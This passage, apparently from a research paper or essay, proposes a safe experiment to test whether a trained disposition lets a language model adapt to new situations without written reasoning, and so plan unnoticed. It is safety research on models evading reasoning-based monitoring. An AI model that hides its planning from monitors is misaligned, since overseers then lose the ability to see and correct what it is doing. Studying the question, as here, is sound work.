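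Researchers could test this safely by training a model to pursue a harmless goal and to behave a certain way while some condition holds. They could then change the condition in situations unlike those in training, and compare the model's behaviour with and without written reasoning. If the model adapted correctly without writing anything, that would support the idea that a stored disposition can guide behaviour in new situations. If it adapted only in familiar situations, or only when it could reason in writing, a stored conclusion would be much less useful for planning unnoticed.
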